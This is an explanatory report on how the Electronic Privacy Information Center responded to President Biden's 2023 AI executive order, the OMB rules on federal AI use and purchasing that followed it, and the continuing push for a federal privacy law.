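# EPIC's response to President Biden's executive order on AI, from its signing to its revocation

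## What did the order do, and what did EPIC say when it was signed?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told US federal agencies how to develop, buy and use artificial intelligence (AI) and placed some duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, by Harris and Jaikaran (2024) of the Congressional Research Service, counts more than 100 specific actions across more than 50 federal bodies. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed.

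The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) welcomed the order on the day it was signed. EPIC is a non-profit research and advocacy group that has worked in Washington since 1994. It says its purpose is to draw public attention to new privacy and civil liberties issues. Its staff publish policy research, speak before Congress, sue to open up government records and file briefs in other parties' lawsuits. According to EPIC's *Press Kit*, it takes no money from companies or government agencies, apart from employers' matching donations and attorneys' fees.

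### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to executive branch officials. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, though few lawyers now dispute that the power exists. An order has legal effect only if it rests on Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's own powers, or on a statute in which Congress has delegated power to the president (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). As head of the executive branch, Biden could direct its departments. To put duties on private AI companies, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute.

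A president cannot raise money by executive order. Congress controls appropriations, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), an order cannot draw more from the Treasury than Congress has approved. A president also cannot bind a successor by executive order. The report gives the example of a notice telling employees of federal contractors that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required the notice in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed that order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

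The wording of Biden's AI order narrowed it further. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, excludes independent regulatory agencies from its definition of "agency". These include the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Biden only "encouraged" them to use their powers. Section 13 made the order subject to available appropriations and ruled out any right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A person wrongly denied a benefit by an agency's software would have had to sue under some other law.

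### Duties, guidance and study

EPIC's statements covered four parts of the order: reporting by AI developers, civil rights, privacy, and the government's own use of AI. They differed considerably in force.

Section 4.2 contained the order's firmest duty on private companies. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training) that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A company had to report its training plans and the security around them, who held the finished model's parameters and how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its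 flaws. Until the Secretary set the technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

These were all disclosure requirements, and Section 4.2 gave the Secretary no power to block a model that did badly in its tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, had written guidance on red-teaming, a company had to share results only from the red-teaming tests it had conducted.

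In section 7, on civil rights, Biden asked mostly for meetings, guidance and study. The Attorney General had to bring together the heads of the federal civil rights offices within 90 days, and had to "consider" offering state and local investigators training on discrimination by automated systems. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had 180 days to explain how existing housing and credit-reporting law applied to tenant-screening software. The Department of Labor had a year to advise federal contractors on AI in hiring. Biden was more direct in ordering that agencies "shall use" their civil rights offices to prevent unlawful discrimination where AI helps to run federal benefits and programmes, though he exempted their civil and criminal enforcement work. He also gave the Attorney General a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, bail, police surveillance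 and predictive policing, and to recommend best practices and "appropriate use limits".

Most of the privacy work in section 9 fell to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agency budgets and issues rules to agencies. OMB had to take steps to identify the commercially available information that agencies buy, meaning data about people sold by data brokers and others, and to evaluate how agencies handle it. The evaluation was to "inform potential guidance". OMB also had 180 days to ask the public how to improve privacy impact assessments, the reviews that the E-Government Act of 2002 requires before an agency buys or builds technology that handles identifiable personal data. NIST had a year to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical way of releasing facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about its members. Section 9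 did not forbid agencies to buy any kind of data or restrict what companies could collect.

Section 10, on the government's own use of AI, was where the order could bind agencies most tightly, though at one remove. Within 150 days OMB had to issue guidance that would make each agency appoint a chief AI officer and follow "required minimum risk-management practices" wherever its AI affected people's rights or safety. Biden named the practices he had in mind:

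- consulting the public and checking the quality of the data
- looking for discriminatory effects and reducing them
- telling people that the agency is using AI
- monitoring the system once it is running
- giving people human review and a remedy when the system decides against them

Biden drew the list from two earlier documents, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. In comments to OSTP in July 2023, EPIC (2023) had pointed to the recommendations that both bodies had already published for those who create, buy and use AI. The order left OMB to specify what each practice would require and which uses it would cover. The guidance did not apply to national security systems. In Section 10, Biden also encouraged agencies to adopt AI. He discouraged broad bans on generative AI, the kind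 that produces text and images, and sought to make it easier for agencies to get commercial AI products.

### The letter of 24 October

Six days before the signing, EPIC wrote to Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris about the staff and money needed to oversee AI. Its main argument, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Executive Order Should Boost Oversight, Privacy Group Urges* (2023), was that the government's capacity to make AI systems protect privacy, civil rights and equity "should be commensurate with the government's capacity to develop, procure, and deploy" them. The signatories, Ben Winters, John Davisson and Kara Williams, reasoned that agencies set standards for AI both by how they use it and by how they regulate it in the sectors they oversee, in a passage quoted in FedScoop's *Privacy group pushes Biden administration on AI resources for agencies*.

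In its summary of the letter, EPIC (2023) asked for more resources for agencies to meet AI transparency requirements and clearer public information about where the government uses AI. It also wanted OMB to rewrite its guidance on privacy impact assessments to cover AI. FedScoop reported that EPIC wanted agencies' AI use case inventories to be easier to use, and suggested that the government share more about the AI tools it was buying, possibly in the same inventories. Agencies had to publish these lists of their AI uses under a 2020 Trump order, and critics had already found errors and poor formatting in them.

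Parts of the signed order resemble these requests. Biden told OMB to issue yearly instructions for the inventories and to expand, as appropriate, what agencies reported about risk. On privacy impact assessments, EPIC had asked for revisions, but Biden ordered only a public consultation on possible revisions. He ordered a hiring drive for AI specialists, partly to help agencies use their enforcement powers against AI risks, but did not require oversight staff to grow in step with AI use. Congress would have to provide the money. Six days was very little time to change such a long text, so the overlap is weak evidence that the letter had any effect.

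### EPIC's statements of 30 and 31 October

On the day of the signing, EPIC put out a press release that "applauds" the White House (EPIC, 2023). Its cited source is a fact sheet the administration had released that morning, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), so EPIC was responding to a summary of the order. EPIC listed "affirmative testing requirements for AI systems" among the order's contents. For private developers, the legal text was weaker than that phrase suggests, because section 4.2 required them to disclose test results but did not itself require them to run the tests.

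Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, called the order a "landmark executive action" because it called on agencies across the government to combat algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated systems, and to build human rights safeguards around AI. He also welcomed its attention to privacy, including the review of data that agencies buy from brokers. Caitriona Fitzgerald, the deputy director, was a little more measured, calling the order "a significant step towards establishing" the guardrails that people need against discrimination by AI systems. Both said that Congress still needed to pass a privacy law.

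The most concrete part of the release concerned guidance that EPIC expected OMB to issue soon on how the government funds and buys AI. EPIC called this guidance "critical" because private companies' AI systems were making a growing number of important government decisions, and because federal grants were paying for AI in police departments, schools and state benefits agencies, which the federal government does not run. Strict purchasing rules could therefore raise standards among private developers without a new statute. EPIC had recently published *Outsourced & Automated*, a report on the risks of the AI systems that state governments buy and how little the public can learn about the purchases.

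Biden's order gave OMB some room to do what EPIC hoped for. Under section 10, OMB had 180 days after issuing its guidance to find an initial way to make AI contracts comply with it. But OMB only had to make recommendations on applying the minimum practices to AI that agencies buy and on independently checking vendors' claims.

EPIC's update the next day, *White House Publishes Wide-Ranging AI Executive Order* (2023), was shorter and more exact. It correctly described the developers' duty as one to share their test results. It also highlighted federal support for privacy-preserving techniques, the evaluation of commercially available data, and more training in how to investigate and prosecute civil rights violations involving AI. EPIC wrote that the order "requires" more training, but the Attorney General only had to consider providing it, or to develop it "as appropriate". EPIC was cautious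 about the government's own use of AI, writing that OMB's forthcoming memo "will dictate the details of how government AI use will change". OMB opened a draft of that memo for comment within days.

EPIC did not mention in either statement that independent regulators were exempt or that the order gave individuals nothing to enforce. It listed the faster purchasing of AI without objection, although a week earlier it had warned the president about deployment outpacing oversight. It mentioned policing only to name police departments among the recipients of federal grants. This was not for lack of interest, since EPIC had cited its own work on AI in the criminal justice system in its July comments. Butler's remark that EPIC "looks forward to working with federal agencies" on the order suggests that the group was already thinking about the rules to come and saw little use in opening with complaints,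 though nobody at EPIC said so.

A week after the signing, EPIC published a fuller analysis, *What Does Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Actually Say?* (Williams, 2023), which sorted the order's instructions by type. Williams, who signed the October letter, found that a large portion were directions to write guidance, best practices or strategies, and she put many others under reports, committees and requests for public input. She called the reporting duty on developers "perhaps the most tangible action". Her reading of the text is fair, and less enthusiastic than the press release.

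### Critics on both sides

Many other groups praised the order. The White House (2023) published a page of approving quotations from legislators, companies, unions and civil rights organisations, though none from EPIC. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called the order "an important next step".

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, was much less satisfied. Its managing director, Caitlin Seeley George, granted that it was good that the administration acknowledged discrimination by AI. But in the group's statement on the day of the signing (Fight for the Future, 2023), she saw a "gaping hole" where limits on law enforcement should have been. She argued that police already use some of the most harmful AI, such as predictive policing and facial recognition, that these tools often use data from brokers, and that their results discriminate, particularly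 against Black people. Yet the order, she wrote, mainly required agencies to produce reports. She also rejected "best practices" for some uses, because in her view there is no good way to let software identify suspects, decide on parole or sentence people. She wanted those uses banned, along with automated hiring and firing and military uses.

Section 7 supports Seeley George's point about the reports, but she went too far in treating them as nearly all the order offered on policing. OMB's minimum practices were to cover any federal use of AI that affected people's rights, with a general exception only for national security systems, so federal police agencies could expect to fall under them. City and state police, who do most of the policing in the United States, would not. EPIC and Fight for the Future both placed their hopes in what agencies would do next, but only Seeley George warned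 that agencies might "do the bare minimum" and leave the order toothless.

The trade association NetChoice thought that Biden had done far too much. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, its vice president Carl Szabo called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme". He argued that many regulations already governed AI and that Biden should have looked at how to apply them, but much of section 7 told officials to apply existing housing, credit and civil rights law to AI. He also argued that new burdens would keep young companies out of the market. Szabo warned that bureaucrats could shut down any AI investment at will, though the reporting rules gave them no such power. He did not speak for the whole industry. Axios (2023) pointed out that Meta, Google and Amazon, all NetChoice members, also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed the order.

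The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a more careful version of the case. Its paper *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* accepts that some of the order was useful, notably easier visas for skilled immigrants, but objects to the method. It argues that Biden stretched the Defense Production Act to reach AI developers, and that agencies might gradually turn NIST's voluntary framework into binding rules that Congress had never passed. The paper also predicts that agencies would use federal purchasing "as an indirect method of AI regulation", and warns that politically motivated purchasing rules could slow AI's development and spread.

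EPIC wanted OMB to use this same buying power. The Future of Privacy Forum, another Washington privacy group, predicted that the influence on the private sector would be "profound", in part because of the requirements for government vendors (FPF, 2023). EPIC and R Street agreed that the government's buying power could change how companies build AI. EPIC saw it as a way to protect people from systems that were already making decisions about them, while R Street worried that the executive branch would use it to regulate an industry for which Congress had passed no such rules.

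## What did EPIC ask of the rules for government AI, and what did it get?

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, OMB published the draft memorandum that EPIC had been waiting for and gave the public until 5 December to comment (OMB, 2023). The draft's rules would also cover AI used by independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission. Biden's order had left these regulators out, but OMB based the draft partly on two statutes about government AI that count them as agencies.

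### How the draft memorandum worked

OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2023), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, told agencies to start by reviewing whether each use of AI was rights-impacting or safety-impacting. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if it could meaningfully affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB also listed purposes that it presumed were rights-impacting or safety-impacting, such as running an electrical grid, matching faces for the police or deciding who gets benefits. An agency's chief AI officer could rebut the presumption for a particular system only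 with a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days.

The minimum practices applied to both classes. Before using the AI, an agency had to write an impact assessment that weighed the expected benefits against the risks and examined the quality of the data. It also had to test the system in conditions close to real use and have the results reviewed by officials who had not helped develop it. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, with a human review at least once a year, and train the staff who operated it. The practices that Biden had named on discrimination, consultation and human review applied only to rights-impacting AI, as did a duty to notify people when the AI had meaningfully influenced a decision against them. OMB also required agencies to let people opt out of such AI where practicable.

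If a system could not meet a practice in time, the agency could ask OMB for an extension. Its chief AI officer could instead waive the practice after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI, though the officer had to reassess it if conditions changed significantly. Without an extension or a waiver, the agency had to stop using the AI by 1 August 2024.

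The draft gave the chief AI officer a great deal of discretion. The officer could take a system out of the strict classes or excuse it from the practices that applied there. The same officer was also responsible for advocating the benefits of AI inside the agency and to the public.

### Checks for every use, and bans on a few

In its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), filed on the day they were due, EPIC praised the minimum practices. But it worried that setting demanding rules for two classes of AI and none for the rest would give agencies and their contractors a reason to keep systems out of those classes or to hand out waivers freely. EPIC therefore asked OMB to require staff training and a basic impact assessment for every use of AI, and to have someone independent oversee how agencies classified their systems. It argued that the assessment would add little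 work, since agencies already had to examine each use to classify it. OMB would only need to make them report the system's purpose and limits, its data, and any training or oversight.

EPIC's example was software that sends notices to people who apply for public benefits. The draft presumed that AI used to decide eligibility was rights-impacting, but it did not mention systems that tell applicants which documents are missing, what the agency has decided or how to appeal. Suppose such a system sends a request for a payslip to an old address. The applicant never replies, a caseworker correctly records that the file is incomplete, and the agency refuses the claim. The applicant has lost the benefit because of the software's error, but the agency could argue that the software was not rights-impacting because it did not decide the claim. EPIC's basic checks would at least have required the agency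 to record what the software did and who oversaw it. They would still not have covered many notice systems, because the draft's definition of AI excluded software that only follows human-written rules.

EPIC also wanted OMB to ban four technologies, or to presume that they broke the rules. It argued that researchers have repeatedly disproved the premise of emotion recognition, that facial expressions reveal universal emotions. It called biometric categorization, which infers traits such as sexuality or terrorist leanings from physical features, a form of "digital phrenology". If a tool rests on a false premise, better testing or training cannot make it work, so a ban makes more sense than a list of precautions. EPIC also named social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or characteristics, but gave no separate argument against it.

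EPIC also opposed one-to-many facial recognition, which compares one face with a large collection. It objected that these systems violate the privacy of millions of people to find one suspect, and that they have falsely matched people of colour up to 100 times as often as people of Eastern European descent. It claimed that such flaws were inherent in the technology. But a NIST study of 189 algorithms, which EPIC cited, found demographic differences in most but not all of them, and a NIST scientist warned against generalising across algorithms. Privacy is the better ground for a ban, because that objection would hold even if the software never made a mistake.

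### Data, disclosure and money

The draft told agencies to check that the data behind an AI system were relevant and of good quality. EPIC also wanted them to show that the data were necessary, a principle known as data minimization. It argued that the more personal data agencies held, the more could be misused or lost in a breach. It proposed that agencies collect, buy or transfer data for AI only where "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a lawful purpose that benefits the people the data describe. For sensitive data, such as data about race or children, it wanted a test of strict necessity. Taken literally, the benefit condition would have made it hard to use AI to investigate fraud or crime, since suspects seldom benefit from being investigated.

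EPIC complained that existing AI use case inventories contained too little information to check an agency's conduct. The Department of Health and Human Services gave a name, an office and a summary of up to 200 words for each use, and the Department of Energy left many entries blank. EPIC asked that inventories include each system's class, any waiver and the reasons for it, the impact assessment, contracts, test results, and reports of errors or harm. With this information, outside researchers could catch problems that the agency had missed or chosen not to disclose.

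EPIC doubted that agencies would comply just because OMB told them to. Several had failed to publish the privacy impact assessments that a statute had required for two decades. EPIC therefore urged OMB to use its strongest power, the review of agency budgets, and to make budget approval depend on following the rules.

EPIC also objected to passages in OMB's draft that directed agencies to remove barriers to using AI and to look for beneficial uses of generative AI. It said an agency should start from a defined need and ask whether AI was the right tool. It wanted OMB to delete the generative AI passage or rewrite it to focus on the technology's errors, bias and threats to privacy.

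### The consular database

The draft did not apply to AI "used as a component of a national security system". By statute, that term covers any information system whose function, operation or use involves intelligence activities. EPIC feared that a little intelligence use could exempt a system that officials mostly used for something else, and gave the State Department's Consular Consolidated Database as an example. Consular staff use the database to decide on visas and passports, but intelligence agencies also have access to it. It holds passport and visa records, including biometric data, and is a gateway to the department's facial recognition system. According to a 2016 press report that EPIC cited, it held more than 290 million passport-related records and 184 million visa records.

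If the State Department treats the whole database as a national security system because intelligence agencies search it, none of the minimum practices apply. The department need not test the matching for racial disparities, or offer human reconsideration to a visa applicant whom the facial recognition system wrongly matches to someone on a watchlist. EPIC wanted the exemption to depend on each use, so that the visa check would have to meet the minimum practices while a search of the same photographs by the National Security Agency would stay exempt. It also asked OMB to make agencies justify each exemption. EPIC showed that the State Department could claim an exemption for this database under the draft, but not that it had ever done so.

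### What EPIC got in March 2024

OMB issued the final rules, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024 as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). They kept the basic procedure and moved the deadline for the minimum practices to 1 December 2024, seven weeks before Trump revoked the order. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), published the same day as the rules, explained how OMB had dealt with 208 submissions. The table compares EPIC's main demands with the result.

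| EPIC's demand | Final rule | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks for every AI use | Agencies class every use, but the minimum practices cover only the two strict classes | No |
| Bans on four technologies | No bans; OMB presumes that one-to-many identification in public spaces is rights-impacting | No |
| Data minimization | Agencies document the data's origin, quality and relevance, with no test of necessity | No |
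| Fuller inventories | Agencies report each use's class, its risks and how they manage them, but need not list contracts or incident reports | Partly |
| Stricter oversight of classing and waivers | Agencies certify and publish these decisions yearly; their own chief AI officers still make them | Partly |
| Budget approval tied to compliance | OMB declined to commit itself to this | No |
| No promotion of AI for its own sake | Promotion stays, with more emphasis on AI's limits and on comparison with alternatives | Mostly no |
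| Narrow national security exemption | Exemption unchanged | No |

EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024), published that day, was more positive than this tally suggests. EPIC had supported much of the draft from the start, including the impact assessments and public notice, which OMB kept. EPIC judged that the memorandum went further than most US rules on AI, but added that its real effect would depend on the agencies.

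EPIC welcomed the new reporting on waivers. The draft had already asked for waivers to appear in the inventories, and OMB now wanted a public summary of each one with its justification. Many other groups had pressed for this. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2023) had asked for the inventories to include waivers and impact assessments, and CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024) attributes a demand about exempted uses to comments from CDT, EPIC and the Center for American Progress. OMB did not credit any single group. It had also heard from people who wanted time limits on waivers or no waivers at all, and it chose one of the milder remedies.

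EPIC also listed opt-outs among the improvements, although the draft had already included them. OMB mostly added detail, including cases where an opt-out might not be appropriate, such as AI used solely to investigate crime or detect fraud. EPIC overstated the consultation requirement too, writing that agencies had to pause an AI use if consultation suggested it would do more harm than good. Under the final text, the agency itself makes that judgment, and OMB explained that negative feedback alone did not require an agency to stop.

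The final rules were clearly weaker than the draft on one point. According to the definition quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), AI was now rights-impacting only if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific individual or entity. Under the draft, an AI risk score that an official read alongside an interview record and a paper file needed only to be one basis for the decision. Under the final rules, the agency could say that the official had relied mainly on the interview. Software that sends benefit notices was now even further from meeting the definition. EPIC asked OMB to extend the classes beyond the "principal basis" test, with good reason, because the change widened the gap it had warned about in December.

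EPIC also criticized the rules on waivers, which it thought still needed stricter oversight, and on AI in national security and the military. OMB replied that Biden's order had itself excluded national security systems, and that agencies could not lightly give a system that label. This is a fair reply to commenters who wanted the exemptions removed, but a weaker one to EPIC, which had asked OMB to interpret the exemption according to how a system was used. OMB could have done that without abolishing the exemption.

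### The case for lighter rules

Other commenters thought that the draft required too much. OMB's summary gives their arguments but not their names. Some said that the definitions were broad enough to cover harmless uses, and others said that having to notify people would overburden agencies. Several objected to documenting training data, which they said was infeasible for very large datasets and threatened vendors' trade secrets. Many said that agencies could not meet the August deadline. One doubted that OMB had any authority to make an agency switch off its AI.

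Most of these complaints reflect a reasonable worry that agencies have a limited number of people who understand AI, and that documenting harmless tools would leave them less time to check dangerous ones or build useful services. OMB gave the example of software that summarises text, which needs far more scrutiny when used on veterans' applications for benefits than on news articles. It made some concessions, adjusting the definitions and extending the deadline by four months. It also confirmed that agencies could rely on "sufficient descriptive information" about a vendor's data, but it kept the data requirements because flawed training data affect how a system performs.

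This objection applies to some of EPIC's proposals much more than others. A short record for every AI use would take little time or money, but a much longer impact assessment would take more, and EPIC wanted to expand the draft's list of data questions from five items to thirteen, including environmental analyses and regular validation studies. EPIC itself predicted that the time and money needed to comply would tempt agencies to under-report their AI. It concluded that OMB had to supervise them more closely, but that prediction also supports using shorter forms.

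### Buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI, and they cannot test what vendors will not show them. EPIC's evidence came from the 621 contracts it reviewed for *Outsourced & Automated*, its 2023 report on AI purchasing by state governments. In its December comment, EPIC said that few of the contracts had strong protections for government data and only a few required an audit. Some agencies had handed the whole operation of a system to the vendor, so officials could not tell why it produced a given result. Vendors such as Deloitte and Thomson Reuters had also used cooperative purchasing, in which agencies share one agreement, to win work without serious scrutiny.

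Switching vendors could be expensive. Michigan abandoned a $47 million unemployment system after litigation revealed thousands of false fraud accusations, then paid Deloitte $59 million for a replacement. EPIC wanted OMB to supply sample contract terms giving agencies control of their data, information from the vendor, and a way to take over the system when the contract ended. It found a useful model for data control in an Illinois contract that made the state sole owner of the work the vendor produced. Its model for audits, a Michigan clause, was less convincing because it let a third party hold the source code and check that it was complete and accurate, but not test whether the system treats people correctly.

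In M-24-10, OMB only made recommendations about purchasing and left firmer steps to a separate memorandum. It encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting grant conditions, but did not extend the practices to federally funded state programmes, an area EPIC had stressed when Biden signed the order.

The next day, OMB asked for ideas on how agencies should buy AI. EPIC answered on 29 April 2024 with the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, and four other groups, including Fight for the Future. EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice's *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget's Request for Information* (2024) cover each stage of a purchase. Before inviting bids, an agency should compare buying AI with building it or using no AI. Bidders should then have to prove that they can meet M-24-10. The groups cited an existing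 rule for this, which lets contracting officers set special standards for a class of purchases, as the Federal Transit Administration does for bus manufacturers. Before awarding the contract, the agency should list the risks and who must deal with each one. It should also secure the right to test the system throughout the contract, and decline to renew if it cannot tell whether the system complies.

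The groups applied this to software that monitors social media. When the FBI sought such a tool, prospective vendors asked whether they might have to run searches on activist organisations, which could violate the First Amendment. The groups argued that the FBI should have responded by sending the purchase back to its AI, privacy and civil rights staff for review. They also wanted vendors to disclose how often their software mistakes neutral posts for hostile ones and whether it can recognise sarcasm. They concluded from the evidence that existing monitoring programmes had done so little good and so much harm that agencies should not buy these tools at all.

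OMB released its purchasing memorandum, M-24-18, in early October 2024. EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Guidance on Federal Government AI Procurement* (2024) welcomed its provisions on vendor transparency, information sharing between agencies, and extra testing for generative AI. EPIC again argued that federal purchasing, which it put at more than $750 billion a year, could raise standards among AI developers. Unlike EPIC's response in March, this one contained no criticism. EPIC did not say whether OMB had adopted the special standards for bidders or the risk registers that the groups had proposed.

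## Why did EPIC say that the order could not replace a privacy law?

OMB's rules could require an agency to test an AI system before using it, but they did not limit the personal data that companies gathered to build such systems. EPIC had raised this problem in a press release on the day Biden signed the order. Alan Butler warned that without a strong privacy law there would be "no meaningful limits" on how companies collect and use people's data for AI. Caitriona Fitzgerald said EPIC would keep asking Congress for a law to limit mass data collection.

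### The argument for a statute

Butler argued that training AI models gives companies a reason to collect more personal data, and that AI also lets them get more out of the data they already hold. According to the press release, large technology companies had spent two decades amassing personal information and were now using it with AI to set interest rates on mortgages and credit cards and to deny people housing or jobs. Testing a model for bias might prevent some of those unfair decisions, but the company would still have the data and could use it for something else.

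The rest of the argument concerns the president's powers. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand reports from the few developers of the largest models, but no comparable statute let him tell app makers, retailers and data brokers in general what they could collect. Congress had to set that limit. Biden evidently agreed, since he repeated his call for a bipartisan privacy law on the day he signed the order.

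John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation, acknowledged in Bloomberg Law's *AI Order Puts Agencies Front and Center in Building Safeguards* (2023) that there were limits on what an executive order could do. But he thought this one showed that the administration shared the principles he wanted in a federal law, and he hoped it would be "a kick in the seat for Congress".

### What existing law already covers

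Butler exaggerated when he said that there would be no meaningful limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and by late 2024 it had brought cases against several data brokers and barred them from selling certain location data. Other federal laws cover single sectors. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act restricts what doctors and insurers may do with health records, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people correct some mistakes in data about them. Many states have passed broader laws. Connecticut and Oregon, for example, require explicit consent before a company collects sensitive data, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

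EPIC had also argued that an existing regulator could do much of what EPIC wanted. In 2022, EPIC and Consumer Reports proposed that the FTC use its power over unfair practices to require data minimization across the economy. This proposal is hard to reconcile with the idea that only Congress could set general limits. The FTC began work on a rule about commercial surveillance that year but had not issued one when Biden left office.

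A more modest version of Butler's claim holds up well. The health privacy law binds a hospital but usually not a fitness app that records the same person's heart rate. A state law protects that state's residents, and an FTC settlement binds only the company that signed it. Regulators can also lose interest or staff. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed restricting data brokers' sales of sensitive financial data, but by March 2026 GAO had noted that the bureau might not continue to oversee AI because the government was phasing it out.

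### What EPIC wants in the law

EPIC's main demand is data minimization, which it had also urged on OMB in December 2023 as a protection against misuse and breaches. Much American privacy practice relies on consent instead, so a company may collect almost anything if the user accepts its terms. Under a minimization rule, a weather app could use a phone's location to provide a forecast, but it could not build a year of location history to sell, even if the user had agreed to it.

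EPIC also wants strong enforcement, including a right for people to sue companies that break the law. It had learned from its dealings with federal agencies that a legal duty can achieve little if nobody can enforce it.

Strict minimization has drawbacks. In January 2025 GAO convened twelve experts on AI and privacy, who warned that removing data from a model can make it considerably less useful. In health and finance, accurate predictions often depend on intimate information. The experts also said that models are difficult to evaluate without sensitive data. A bank that holds no data on race, for instance, will struggle to find out whether its lending software treats Black applicants worse. EPIC wants companies to collect less data and to test for discrimination, and these aims can conflict. A privacy law could resolve the conflict if Congress included a provision that treats such testing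 as a legitimate purpose and sets safeguards for it.

### The bills in Congress

Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2022, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill combined data minimization rules and a limited right to sue with a provision overriding most state privacy laws. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, objected that it did not guarantee the protections her home state of California already had, and the House never voted on it. In June 2024, the committee cancelled a planned vote on a successor bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, after Republican leaders objected, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

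House Republicans tried again in 2026 with the SECURE Data Act. Fitzgerald testified at a hearing on the bill on 3 June, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Supporters wanted one national standard to replace the privacy laws of 22 states. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said that small businesses were struggling with the differences between those laws, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, saw the bill partly in terms of rivalry with China. "We're not competing with Europe to regulate," he said, but added that the country also had to protect people's data. Opponents thought the bill would create a weak framework that favoured companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

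Watts has a good argument for a single law, since a small online shop can hardly employ a lawyer for each state. But the argument does not settle how strict that law should be, because a strict national standard would also spare the shop from comparing 22 statutes. The harder choice is whether to accept a national law that is weaker than the best state laws and replaces them. People in states with no privacy law would gain from it, while Californians could lose protections they already have. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states go further, but businesses would still face much of the patchwork they complain about.

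Later that June, House leaders reached a bipartisan agreement on a narrower bill about children's online safety, with provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy compliance services, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September. The United States still had no comprehensive privacy law when GAO reported in March 2026.

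### Privacy impact assessments

Biden had more room to act on the government's own handling of personal data, because Congress had already legislated on it. Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to conduct privacy impact assessments (PIAs) for new technology and new collections of personal data. The agency must explain what it will collect and why, how it will use and secure the data, who else will receive them, and what notice or choice people will have. OMB decides what else a PIA must contain and can require one for a system already in use.

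EPIC thought that OMB could use the E-Government Act to oversee government AI without waiting for Congress. It made this case to the White House in an August 2023 memo, *Integrating AI Requirements Into Section 208 Privacy Impact Assessments* (2023), almost three months before the order. EPIC argued that AI software counts as "information technology" under the Act, so OMB could add questions about AI to the privacy impact assessments. Agencies would have to say which decisions a system supports, what data trained it, what it can do beyond its intended purpose and how often they would test it. EPIC also wanted to bar agencies from using any system whose privacy risk exceeded a common limit.

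The legal argument is convincing for software that processes personal records. The risk limit is harder to derive from section 208, which lets OMB decide what assessments contain but does not mention banning the systems that agencies assess. EPIC conceded that privacy impact assessments were "not a full regulatory solution" and that separate prohibitions would be needed.

OMB asked the public about PIAs in January 2024, as Biden had ordered. Jake Wiener, a lawyer at EPIC, welcomed the request but called it "so long overdue" in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB wants public input on privacy impact assessments* (2024). EPIC's reply of 1 April gave more space to agencies' neglect of the existing law than to AI. It cited a 2022 GAO survey in which only 6 of 24 agencies said they always began PIAs early enough to affect a system's design. An agency that has already paid for and deployed a system has little reason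 to redesign it because of a late assessment.

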